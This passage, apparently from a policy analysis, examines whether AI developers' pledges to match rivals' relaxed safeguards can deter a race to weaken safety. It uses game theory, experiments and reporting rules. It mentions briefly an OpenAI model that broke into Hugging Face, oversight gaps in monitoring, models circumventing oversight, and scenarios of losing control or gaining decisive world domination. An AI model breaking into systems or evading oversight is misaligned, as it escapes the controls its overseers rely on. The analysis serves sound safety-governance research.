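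Converting the seconds into months is also risky. Taken literally, the follow-up by Friedman and Oprea would mean that in a three-year race, a response lag of four and a half months halves cooperation and a lag of nine months ends it. Those figures depend on one set of payoffs and a known end date. The lag's share of the contest is more informative than the number of months, since it suggests that a lag can seriously damage cooperation well before it takes up most of the contest.

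Every player could see the other's move on a screen, either immediately or at the end of a step. Players didn't have to investigate whether the other had defected, or get an organisation to agree on a response. A developer that relaxes a safeguard during training may leave no sign that its rivals can see.

The prisoner's dilemmas also paid players by the second. A first mover kept what it had already earned, but once the other player matched its move, both earned at the same rate. In the market-entry game, the first entrant earned at a higher rate than the late entrant for the rest of the game, so it kept some advantage even after the response. But this advantage was proportional to the lag, so an immediate response left none. These experiments therefore test how a delay affects deterrence, but not what happens when the first mover gains a lead that even a prompt response cannot remove.

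### Shops that promise to match

Quick matching has worried competition authorities for decades. In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a shared computer system that let them monitor one another's fares and quickly adjust their own. Friedman and Oprea report that, according to the US Department of Justice, this helped the airlines keep fares high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. A shop's promise to match competitors' prices can have a similar effect without such a system, because its customers do the monitoring.

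*An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees* (Datta and Offenberg, 2006) describes a laboratory market in which two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $5 to supply. Ten computerised buyers will each pay up to $10 for one unit, go to the cheaper seller, and split evenly if the prices are equal. At $10, each seller makes $25. If one cuts its price to $9.99, it wins all ten buyers and makes $49.90, so without guarantees the sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to $5. If both guarantee to match the other's price, a cut by one lowers both prices to $9.99 and attracts no new buyers. The seller that made the cut earns $24.95, five cents less than before.

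A price-matching guarantee acts like an immediate response that removes the whole gain from undercutting. In the experiment, sellers could choose every four rounds whether to offer one, after which they met a new competitor. Prices were significantly higher when guarantees were available. However, guarantees do not determine the final price. Dugar (2007), in *Price-Matching Guarantees and Equilibrium Selection in a Homogenous Product Market*, notes that theory allows any price between the competitive and monopoly levels once all sellers offer them. Joint restraint in a stag hunt is likewise possible but not assured.

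Datta and Offenberg also gave some sellers a cost advantage. If one seller's cost is $2 and the other's is $8, sharing the market at $10 earns the lower-cost seller $40, but charging $7.99 earns it $59.90, because its competitor would lose money by matching. A promise to match is a weak deterrent if the other side knows that keeping it would be ruinous, and in theory the higher-cost seller does better not to offer a guarantee at all. If the higher-cost seller's cost were $5, the lower-cost seller would have to charge less than $5 to drive it out and would make under $30, so sharing would be better. In the experiment, sellers with unequal costs used guarantees less and charged lower prices than sellers with equal costs, though prices stayed above those in markets without guarantees.

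All this assumes that buyers get the lower price automatically. Hviid and Shaffer, in *Hassle costs* (1999), asked what happens if buyers must go to the trouble of requesting a refund. Suppose no buyer thinks a refund of less than 10 cents is worth claiming. If one seller cuts its price from $10 to $9.95, buyers will switch to it rather than claim five cents from its competitor, and it will make $49.50 instead of $25. The competitor has the same incentive to go lower, so the price falls step by step. Hviid and Shaffer show that between similar sellers, guarantees then cannot support any price increase, however small the hassle. Between dissimilar sellers they can support some increase, but prices stay well below the level that would maximise joint profits.

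Trost (2016), in *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders*, objects that this result depends on sellers setting their prices simultaneously. If one seller sets its price first and the other reacts, guarantees can keep prices above the competitive level as long as the hassle is below a threshold.

In *Hassle Costs, Price-Matching Guarantees and Price Competition*, Dugar and Sorensen (2006) tested the argument in the laboratory. They ran four versions of a one-shot market, varying the proportion of buyers for whom claiming the match was a hassle. Theory predicts the competitive price in all four, because even a few such buyers may make undercutting worthwhile. But prices differed significantly between versions. Datta and Offenberg read this study and an earlier one by Dugar as supporting the collusive theory only where claiming is no hassle. Hassle seems to weaken guarantees, but perhaps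 less abruptly than the theory implies, much as short lags weakened cooperation without destroying it.

Outside the laboratory, shops differ in too many ways for a simple comparison, so Mamadehussene, in *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees*, used a statistical model to estimate what tyre prices would have been without guarantees. The study found that on balance the guarantees softened competition, so the obstacles to claiming a match do not always stop the promise from working.

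The conditions in OpenAI's clause are a kind of hassle cost. If a rival relaxed its safeguards only slightly, OpenAI might reasonably decide that a response wasn't worth the trouble. The parallel is imperfect, because in the model a price cut of a few cents can win every customer, while a slight relaxation of safeguards would probably bring only a slight gain. But a rival could relax its safeguards in many steps, each too small to provoke a response, and end up with a considerable advantage.

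## Where the delay comes from when AI developers respond

In the laboratory, a player saw a defection on the screen and could answer it in under a second. A frontier developer that wants to match a rival's relaxation has to get through five stages:

1. The relaxation becomes visible to outsiders.
2. The responder confirms it.
3. The responder decides to follow.
4. The responder lowers its own safeguard.
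5. The responder recovers the ground it has lost in the meantime.

After the fourth stage the two developers have the same policy again, but the first mover may still be ahead, so the response lag runs to the end of the fifth stage. All five stages might take a couple of months for a filter on a released model, but the fifth stage alone could take more than a year for a safeguard that a rival skips during training.

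### How a relaxation becomes visible

Anyone can detect a change to a released model, sometimes within hours, by sending it requests that it used to refuse. It is harder to see what a developer did before the release. For that, outsiders depend largely on the safety report, called a system card or model card, that developers usually publish with a new model.

Developers sometimes publish safety reports weeks after releasing a model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Other reports have been on time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra came out with a full system card on 3 September, the day of the release. Until a report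 appears, rivals have little evidence of whether the developer skipped a safeguard, and the delay alone doesn't show that it did.

Lapses inside a company can stay hidden for longer. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other internal work in which models used tools. The gap was probably not deliberate, but a competitor would have had just as little chance of noticing if OpenAI had dropped the monitoring on purpose.

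Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic generally discloses changes to its safeguards in the next report. If it dropped a safeguard the day after one of these dates, the public might not learn of it for about seven months. If the change were equally likely at any time and Anthropic always used the full 30 days, the average wait would be two and a half months with quarterly reports and four months with half-yearly ones. A 30-day deadline applies when Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public.

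### What developers must report, and to whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both set reporting deadlines. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments | At or before deployment | The public |
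| SB 53 | A material change to its safety framework, with reasons | 30 days | The public |
| SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
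| EU Code | A serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The shortest reporting deadlines do little to help a developer learn that a rival has weakened its safeguards. They cover incidents, such as a death or a breach, and switching off a safeguard does not count as one. They also start only when the rival becomes aware of the incident, and the reports go to officials. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a competitor could not obtain them that way.

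SB 53's publication rules help more. A launch like Grok 4's, where the safety report came weeks later, would now risk a penalty. A developer that rewrites its framework must disclose the change within a month. If it quietly stops following the framework without rewriting it, it breaks the law and can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but no deadline forces it to tell anyone.

Coverage is still weakest for models used internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets both sets of rules, covers these models only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI also lists notification by regulators or the press among the ways it expects to learn of safety incidents. Since it may learn of its own incidents this way, it can hardly count on learning of a competitor's any sooner.

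### Confirming what a rival has done

The safeguard-matching clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies if a rival releases or develops a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a relaxation in training or internal use can count. OpenAI's announcement of the clause mentioned only release. OpenAI would still have to "rigorously confirm" the relaxation, which is much harder when the model has never left the rival's data centres.

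One of the two things a developer has to confirm is that the rival's system has reached a High or Critical capability. This can take weeks, even with full access to the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its own model, Astra. On 1 September, 25 days later, it concluded after further testing that Astra had reached that level. A competitor with only public access would probably need longer, and one with no access might never be sure.

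The other is that the rival's safeguards are not comparable to OpenAI's. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for High capabilities "super vague" and criticizes it for leaving the required level of assurance unclear. If outsiders cannot tell how strong OpenAI's own safeguards have to be, it is difficult to show that a rival's fall short.

The Astra case shows that it can be hard to tell whether a developer has relaxed its safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but continued those that met its new, stricter security requirements. A rival might have seen this as a relaxation, because some development continued, or as compliance, because OpenAI had tightened its controls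 and had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. The rival could not have settled the question from published documents.

A developer can tighten its safeguards on suspicion alone, as OpenAI did as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. But OpenAI needs confirmation before it can loosen them under its clause on matching a rival's weaker safeguards. This caution is sensible because wrongly loosening safeguards could kill people, which is worse than the money lost by wrongly tightening them. However, it makes the response that is supposed to deter rivals slower than OpenAI's other decisions.

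Anthropic's commitment about competitors with strong safety measures holds only while Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors are careful. If the commitment were in force and a credible rumour cast doubt on one competitor, the evidence might no longer be strong enough to require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic could respond sooner than OpenAI because it would not have to prove that a competitor had relaxed its safeguards, but it would risk punishing a rival that had done nothing wrong.

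### Deciding, and lowering the safeguard

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and company leadership would have to decide whether an adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk, while a board committee oversees them. Because OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, it would also have to prepare a defence of a decision many people would dislike.

Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This has not been slow in practice, as Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, four to six weeks apart, though most of the changes were modest. The board and the Trust must also both approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on a marginal risk analysis. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviewers finish before the two bodies consider a risk report. It asks reviewers to comment within 30 days,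 so waiting for them could add about a month to some decisions.

AI companies can add safeguards quickly. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra on 7 August, it was already expanding its safety tests and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the framework required those safeguards. A decision to remove safeguards would meet more resistance inside the company, and two weeks seems an optimistic estimate of how long it would take.

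Carrying out the decision is quick if the safeguard is separate software. A developer can disable a classifier, a program that screens requests or answers for dangerous content, in a day or two. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, partly because of new training techniques. OpenAI might not have to retrain the model to undo this, because its framework calls for testing dangerous capabilities on a version that hardly ever refuses. If that version is a separate variant of the model, OpenAI may already have a less restricted one.

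### A filter and a training run

A change of policy stops a developer from falling further behind but does not recover the time already lost. That loss matters a great deal in training, because a developer can't go back and use computing time it left unused last spring. It hardly matters with a filter, since the two developers' products are on an equal footing once both have switched theirs off.

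Suppose that on 1 January a rival switches off a filter on a released model. Removing safety checks is tempting because it would make the product cheaper to run and less annoying to use. Monitoring takes computing power, and OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Suppose instead that two equally advanced developers have each put off a large training run for at least a year while they build better safeguards. On 1 January the rival secretly starts its run, and it releases the resulting model five months later. The dates below are illustrative. They are based on the cases above where those give guidance, and the rest are guesses.

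| Stage completed | Filter on a released model | Training run that was to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation visible | 4 January | 1 June |
| Confirmed | 29 January | 1 July |
| Decision to follow | 12 February | 15 July |
| Own safeguard lowered | 14 February | 1 August, when its own run starts |
| Ground recovered | 14 March, allowing a month for customers to return | Depends on the relative pace of progress |

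The response to the filter takes about ten weeks in all. With the running payoffs, matching deters if the lag is no longer than 17 months at an effective discount rate of 0.5, or 4 months at a rate of 2, so matching after ten weeks would deter at either rate. It would also meet the stricter test of risk dominance, which allows lags of about 12 and 3 months respectively.

In the training case, the responder starts seven months after the first mover. If both then progress at the same pace, it stays seven months behind. It can catch up only by moving faster, perhaps by copying what the leader has shown to work. OpenAI writes that advanced AI capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly".

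Let D be the delay before the responder starts, and suppose that it then progresses faster than the leader by a fraction s. It gains s months on the leader every month, so it needs D/s months to close the gap, and the whole lag is

L = D × (1 + 1/s).

If the responder is 50% faster than the leader, it needs another 14 months, for a total of 21, which is too slow to deter even at a discount rate of 0.5. If it is twice as fast, the total is 14 months, which satisfies the timing condition but not risk dominance.

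These totals are somewhat too pessimistic because they assume that the leader keeps its full advantage until the responder catches up. If the advantage instead shrinks steadily as the gap closes, the 21-month response deters about as well as a complete response after 14 months. That is barely enough to deter at a rate of 0.5. At a rate of 2 it fails, and so would a response that removed the whole lead at seven months, when the responder starts its own run.

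The formula also shows why the early stages matter. For a responder that is 50% faster, each month of delay before it starts adds three months to the time until it draws level. If a committee takes an extra month to decide, it delays the company by one month when the decision is whether to remove a filter, but by three when it is whether to restart a training run.

OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. If it had learned in September that a competitor had carried on without comparable precautions, it could have relaxed the new rules for future runs, but it could not have recovered the lost weeks of training. A developer that worries about this has a reason to avoid pausing, even if it fully intends to match a rival's weaker safeguards.

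### Staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI's framework requires its safeguards to remain more protective than those of the rival it is responding to, a point the announcement left open. OpenAI must also share information to validate this. The stated purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom. If a rival removes a filter, OpenAI can weaken its own but must keep some of it, so the rival keeps part of its advantage.

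It is hard to say how large a part, because the framework does not set a margin. Under the framework, OpenAI could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than a rival's. But it has to convince outsiders that they are still stronger, and safeguards are so difficult to measure that a small difference would be hard to demonstrate. OpenAI would probably have to keep a clearly visible margin.

A partial response can still deter if it is fast. At a discount rate of 0.5, a response to the filter that is certain to come after ten weeks deters if it removes at least 55% of the difference between relaxing alone and relaxing jointly. In the training case, with a responder that is 50% faster and a lead that shrinks steadily, the response would have to remove nearly 90% of that difference. OpenAI's condition could therefore easily defeat deterrence where matching is slow, though it is fairly harmless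 where matching is quick.

OpenAI is also limited to adjusting its safeguards in the capability area concerned. A rival that trains a general-purpose model without proper protection against cyber risks may gain in every area, including coding and scientific research. OpenAI could respond by loosening its cyber safeguards, but it would have to keep its biological safeguards even if they were also slowing it down.

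### No known use of the clauses

No developer appears to have invoked a safeguard-matching clause. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so, but its publications on Astra mention no adjustment made because of a rival. OpenAI instead reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which the least careful developers set the pace, had not yet arisen.

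That might mean that the clauses deter, that no rival has clearly crossed the line, or that one has and nobody could confirm it. In any of these cases, a developer considering relaxing its safeguards first has no precedent for judging how fast the others would respond. The estimates above for deciding and acting have the same weakness, since they rest on cases in which companies made their safeguards stricter.

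OpenAI could also respond without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' deployed models already pose, based on public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that this has affected the outcome, or to stay more protective than any other developer. OpenAI could therefore weaken a safeguard at its next launch without saying why. This would save time, but a response that OpenAI has never described as one is less likely to deter a rival.

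### Whether leaks make detection faster

Rivals can learn that a developer has weakened its safeguards without a formal report. Employees talk to journalists or move to competitors, and outside researchers test new models within hours of release. If rivals usually find out in these ways, the first stage of the delay could be much shorter than it would be if they relied on the required reports.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputed the report and maintained that the team still existed. A competitor would have heard of an internal change within weeks, but would not have known whether it had weakened any safeguard.

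Leaks about gradual changes can come much later. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. Such reports reveal a trend but may not show when it began or whether it went far enough to justify a response.

Public testing is most useful for filters, where detection is already quick. It cannot show whether a developer monitored its training runs. To find that out, rivals would have to rely on people who were there, and companies can limit how many people know. Anthropic used to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, which is still a large number of people to keep quiet, while the rest see a version with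 minimal redactions. OpenAI also began admitting outside assessors in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but their job is to evaluate OpenAI, not to inform its competitors.

In the training example, a leak could speed up the response. Suppose news of the rival's secret run gets out after six weeks instead of five months, but the rival denies it and the responder needs two months to confirm it. The responder then starts its own run in mid-May instead of August. If it is 50% faster than the rival, it draws level after about 13 months instead of 21. If the lead shrinks steadily, this response deters about as well as a complete one that comes after nine months. At a discount rate of 0.5, that is fast enough to pass even the test of risk dominance.

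If the responder acted on the leak without waiting for confirmation, it could start another two months earlier. Anthropic might be able to do that, because doubt about a competitor is enough to release it from its commitment. OpenAI's clause does not allow it. Leaks can therefore shorten the lag considerably, but a developer gets the full benefit only if it is willing to relax its safeguards based on a disputed news story. Doing so may start the race it was trying to prevent.

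## Gains that survive the response, and winner-take-all prizes

A response can stop a first mover from gaining more but still leave it with what it has already gained. The calculations so far have mostly used P, the payoff from joint relaxation, as the first mover's payoff after the response. That fits the filter example, but in the training-run example the responder may stay seven months behind, which would leave the first mover with more than P.

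### The lasting-lead condition

Let A, the lasting lead, be the yearly advantage that the first mover keeps after the responder has matched. The first mover then gets T until the response and P + A afterwards, so matching deters if

exp(−rL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − A).

Once P + A reaches R, the right-hand side reaches 1 and no positive lag is short enough to deter the first mover. The first mover gains before the response and loses nothing after it, so the game stays a prisoner's dilemma even if the responder always keeps its promise. With the payoffs in the running example, this happens when A is 2.

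The arithmetic is the same as for a partial response, and a lasting lead of 1 is equivalent to leaving a quarter of the gain in place. But a responder can choose to respond fully instead of partially, while it may be unable to remove a lasting lead even by dropping all its safeguards.

The size of the lead often depends on the lag, because a slow response gives the first mover more time to pull ahead. Suppose each month without a response permanently raises the first mover's payoff by a third of a unit a year, so that A = 4L. An instant response then leaves no lead, and fast matching can still deter. The table shows the longest lags at which matching still deters.

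| Effective discount rate | No lasting lead | Fixed lead, A = 1 | Lead that grows with the lag, A = 4L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 4.1 years | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months | 3 months |

Patience helps much less when the lead grows with the lag. With A = 4L, a six-month lag raises P + A to R, so even a patient developer faces no later penalty. With these payoffs, a responder that stays seven months behind in training can't deter the first mover at any discount rate.

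The lead may also reduce the responder's payoff, which makes restraint riskier. Suppose the first mover keeps an extra 1 a year after the response and the responder gets 0 instead of 1. With a six-month lag and r = 0.5, relaxing first is worth 2.7, so joint restraint, at 3, is still stable. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to match or to relax at once averages 1.5 by keeping its safeguards and 1.8 by relaxing them, compared with 1.9 and 1.4 without the lasting lead. Developers that do not trust each other may therefore relax their safeguards even though the response is fast enough to satisfy the timing condition.

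### Races that only one side can win

A winner-take-all prize goes almost entirely to whoever finishes first, and leaves no later period in which to respond. Economists model such contests as preemption games, in which each player decides when to act and the first to act gets more. Their usual example is a patent race.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, consider two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with their research experience. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately, even though its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's. Both firms can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit from continuing even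 against a competitor. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would have to quit.

This is a problem for a promise to match, which is believable only if the developer making it would benefit from following its rival. In a race like this one, following costs money and probably wins nothing. A developer that has fallen behind may do better to give up, and a first mover that knows this has little to fear from the promise.

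The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways it might. If the research has two stages, the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. It may also catch up unseen if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. In their model with a delay, firms advance up to two steps per period and cannot see a competitor's latest move until the period ends. Tied firms race at full speed unless the finish is far off, a firm one step behind may try to catch up, and a firm two steps behind quits. As the periods become shorter, any firm that is behind quits. The delay helps the follower in this model because the follower is the one moving unseen, whereas it helps the first mover when a developer secretly relaxes its safeguards.

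Uncertainty also keeps followers in the race. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) describes two models by Harris and Vickers. In the 1985 model, firms take turns making costly steps towards a finish line, and competitors quit as soon as one firm is ahead. In the 1987 model, the duration of each step is uncertain, and competitors no longer quit immediately. AI research is full of uncertainty, and developers that trail the leaders have often kept going, so they would probably not quit immediately either. But the further a responder has fallen behind, the less it stands to gain by matching.

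Hopenhayn and Squintani study firms that improve an invention in secret and decide when to patent it. If the firms could see each other's progress, fear of being beaten would make each willing to patent a less developed invention, which would push the other to move even sooner. Secrecy slows this process. AI developers under similar pressure might release models before their safeguards are ready, and knowing how capable a rival's models are could make them hurry more. But developers can match a rival's safeguards only if they know about them. Openness about capabilities and openness about safeguards may therefore have opposite effects.

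### Could one developer win everything?

The most extreme prize in the literature on AI is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the winner could keep its position indefinitely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do.

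Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that a short lead could be enough, because if AI rapidly accelerated its own development, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, applies this to deterrence, arguing that a country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, but once a rival has switched on an obedient superintelligence, there is no time to build another in retaliation.

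*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the conditions that would have to hold for superintelligence to give a state a decisive military advantage. The leap in military capability would have to be extremely fast, because other states could otherwise keep up or intervene. It would also have to leave nuclear powers unable to retaliate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. A developer whose AI is at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so it would need a large lead. They see several obstacles to getting one:

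- Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, which take time to manufacture.
- Competitors can train their models on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model outright. AI companies' security is well below what would stop a determined state.
- A state that expected to be dominated might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
- Very rapid progress increases the risk that people lose control of the AI, in which case no developer has won.

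They do not consider these points conclusive. For instance, AI companies might improve their security, and nobody knows which attacks a threatened state would risk. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes another common argument, that coalitions would form to counterbalance the front-runner.

Most of this debate concerns states. A company would also face its own government, which could seize its models or shut it down. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to overpower that government too, but a company would have to gain that control before the government stopped it. It is therefore doubtful that skipping a safeguard would win a company world domination. But a smaller prize could also undermine deterrence, and the developer only has to believe the prize exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of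 an AI Race* (2026) notes that worries about a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

### A prize worth 100

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. The loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe would destroy the prize. If both keep their safeguards, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. Restraint is then worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 100, or 47.5, to each developer.

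If one developer relaxes its safeguards and the other never responds, the first mover's chance of finishing first rises to 70% and the risk of catastrophe rises to 20%. Relaxing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100, or 56, so the first mover gains by doing it. If the rival matches instantly, the first mover's chance returns to 50% but the risk stays at 20%. Relaxing is then worth only 40, and the promise to match deters it.

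A slower response leaves the first mover with part of its advantage. At a 20% risk, the first mover gains by relaxing its safeguards if its chance of winning stays above 47.5/80, or about 59%. If each month of head start adds two percentage points to that chance, up to the maximum of 70%, the response must come within about five months to deter. A response after ten weeks leaves the first mover with a 55% chance, worth 44, which is low enough to deter it. A seven-month head start gives it a 64% chance, worth 51, so it still gains by relaxing.

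The size of the prize does not affect these limits. Doubling it doubles every payoff, so a dominant share of the market creates the same incentives as world domination, as long as relaxing safeguards changes the odds of winning and the risk of catastrophe by the same amounts in both cases. This holds only if a catastrophe is no worse for a developer than losing.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a similar contest between two countries. A country that accelerates is more likely to reach AGI first, but both countries face more danger when AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. If the other country never responds, the first country benefits from accelerating unless the added danger causes it more than 20 in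 expected harm.

In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, AGI may arrive in any round, and if one country accelerates, both accelerate from the next round on. Moving first then improves a country's odds of winning only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. If the chance of that is 5%, a shared cost of just over 1 is enough to deter, leaving aside any profits made before AGI. Matching can therefore deter even when winning the prize ends the contest, as long as nobody is likely to win it during the lag.

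This model returns the odds to 50% as soon as both countries accelerate, so neither keeps a lead. If the first mover kept a 55% chance, the shared cost would have to be nearly 6 to deter it from accelerating. A small lasting advantage can matter more than a large brief one because it applies whenever the prize is won.

### When shared danger deters without a promise

The main objection to this analysis is that matching may be unnecessary. A developer that causes a catastrophe suffers from it too, and this could be reason enough not to relax its safeguards. In the example, if relaxing first raises the risk of catastrophe above about 32%, it is worth less than restraint even if the rival never responds, so the game is already a stag hunt.

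That threshold treats catastrophe as no worse than losing. If a developer values catastrophe at −100, making it as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to about 16%. Below the threshold, the danger still allows a slower response to deter. The table shows the longest head start at which matching deters, again assuming each month adds two points to the first mover's chance of winning.

| Risk of catastrophe after one developer relaxes | Catastrophe no worse than losing | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good |
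|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| 20% | 5 months | No response needed |
| 30% | 9 months | No response needed |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares a race to superintelligence with a world in which nobody builds it. A 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The post cites estimates of 10% or more from Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One reader replied that leaders might also value winning very highly, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

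A more serious difficulty is that dropping a safeguard is usually a much smaller decision than building superintelligence. A chief executive who puts the overall risk at 10% may think that one safeguard reduces it by a tenth of a percentage point. The decision depends on the risk that relaxing adds. In the example, a minor relaxation that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51% is worthwhile unless it raises the risk from 5% to more than about 6.9%. A developer can be very worried about AI and still find many such steps worthwhile.

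*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already shown how safety can erode even when a disaster would leave every team with nothing. In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. The teams' enmity determines how much they mind losing, and at full enmity they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

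If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, two teams at full enmity choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk rises to 80% with five teams at full enmity and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity. Knowing more can also increase the danger. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the formulas give two teams at full enmity no risk when neither knows any capability, 33% when each knows its own, and 42% when each knows both. The teams in this model do not respond to each other's safety choices, so it describes the effect of shared danger without matching.

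*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can be worse than losing the race. If catastrophe is bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it is less bad, each may pause only if it trusts the other to pause, or both may race. Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

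If one state is ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. The leader would then rather stay paused than join a dangerous race, so it could not credibly threaten to match the laggard. Roussel and colleagues believe a joint pause is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is growing. Some of their evidence comes from opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Such polls are weak evidence of how the leaders of states or companies weigh the risks.

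### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race too dangerous. Losing control of an AI that could defeat a superpower's army would be disastrous. Rival states would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of the AI could overthrow their own government. States should therefore prefer joint restraint and race only if they expect others to race. Companies could also lose control of such an AI, but they don't face military attack from rival companies.

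Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They start with 4 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint. Because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, they lower the 4 to 3, which removes the temptation to race first. They warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, but their conclusion depends on the two values being equal, which they do not demonstrate. If racing alone were worth 3.1, it would still be better than restraint against a rival that never responded. But the temptation would be so small that, with 1 for joint racing and r = 0.5, even a response six years late would deter racing, provided that no lead survived the response.

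Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger will not stop a race that has already begun. Tan compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival do so. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever deploys first, so that harm cancels out of the comparison. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. Leading is then better than following whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad a catastrophe would be.

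Leading is better than nothing only if the prize is worth more than 37.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, or more than 112.5 when the loss is 400. Between the lower and upper limits, each side deploys even though it expects a net loss from doing so. This range, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

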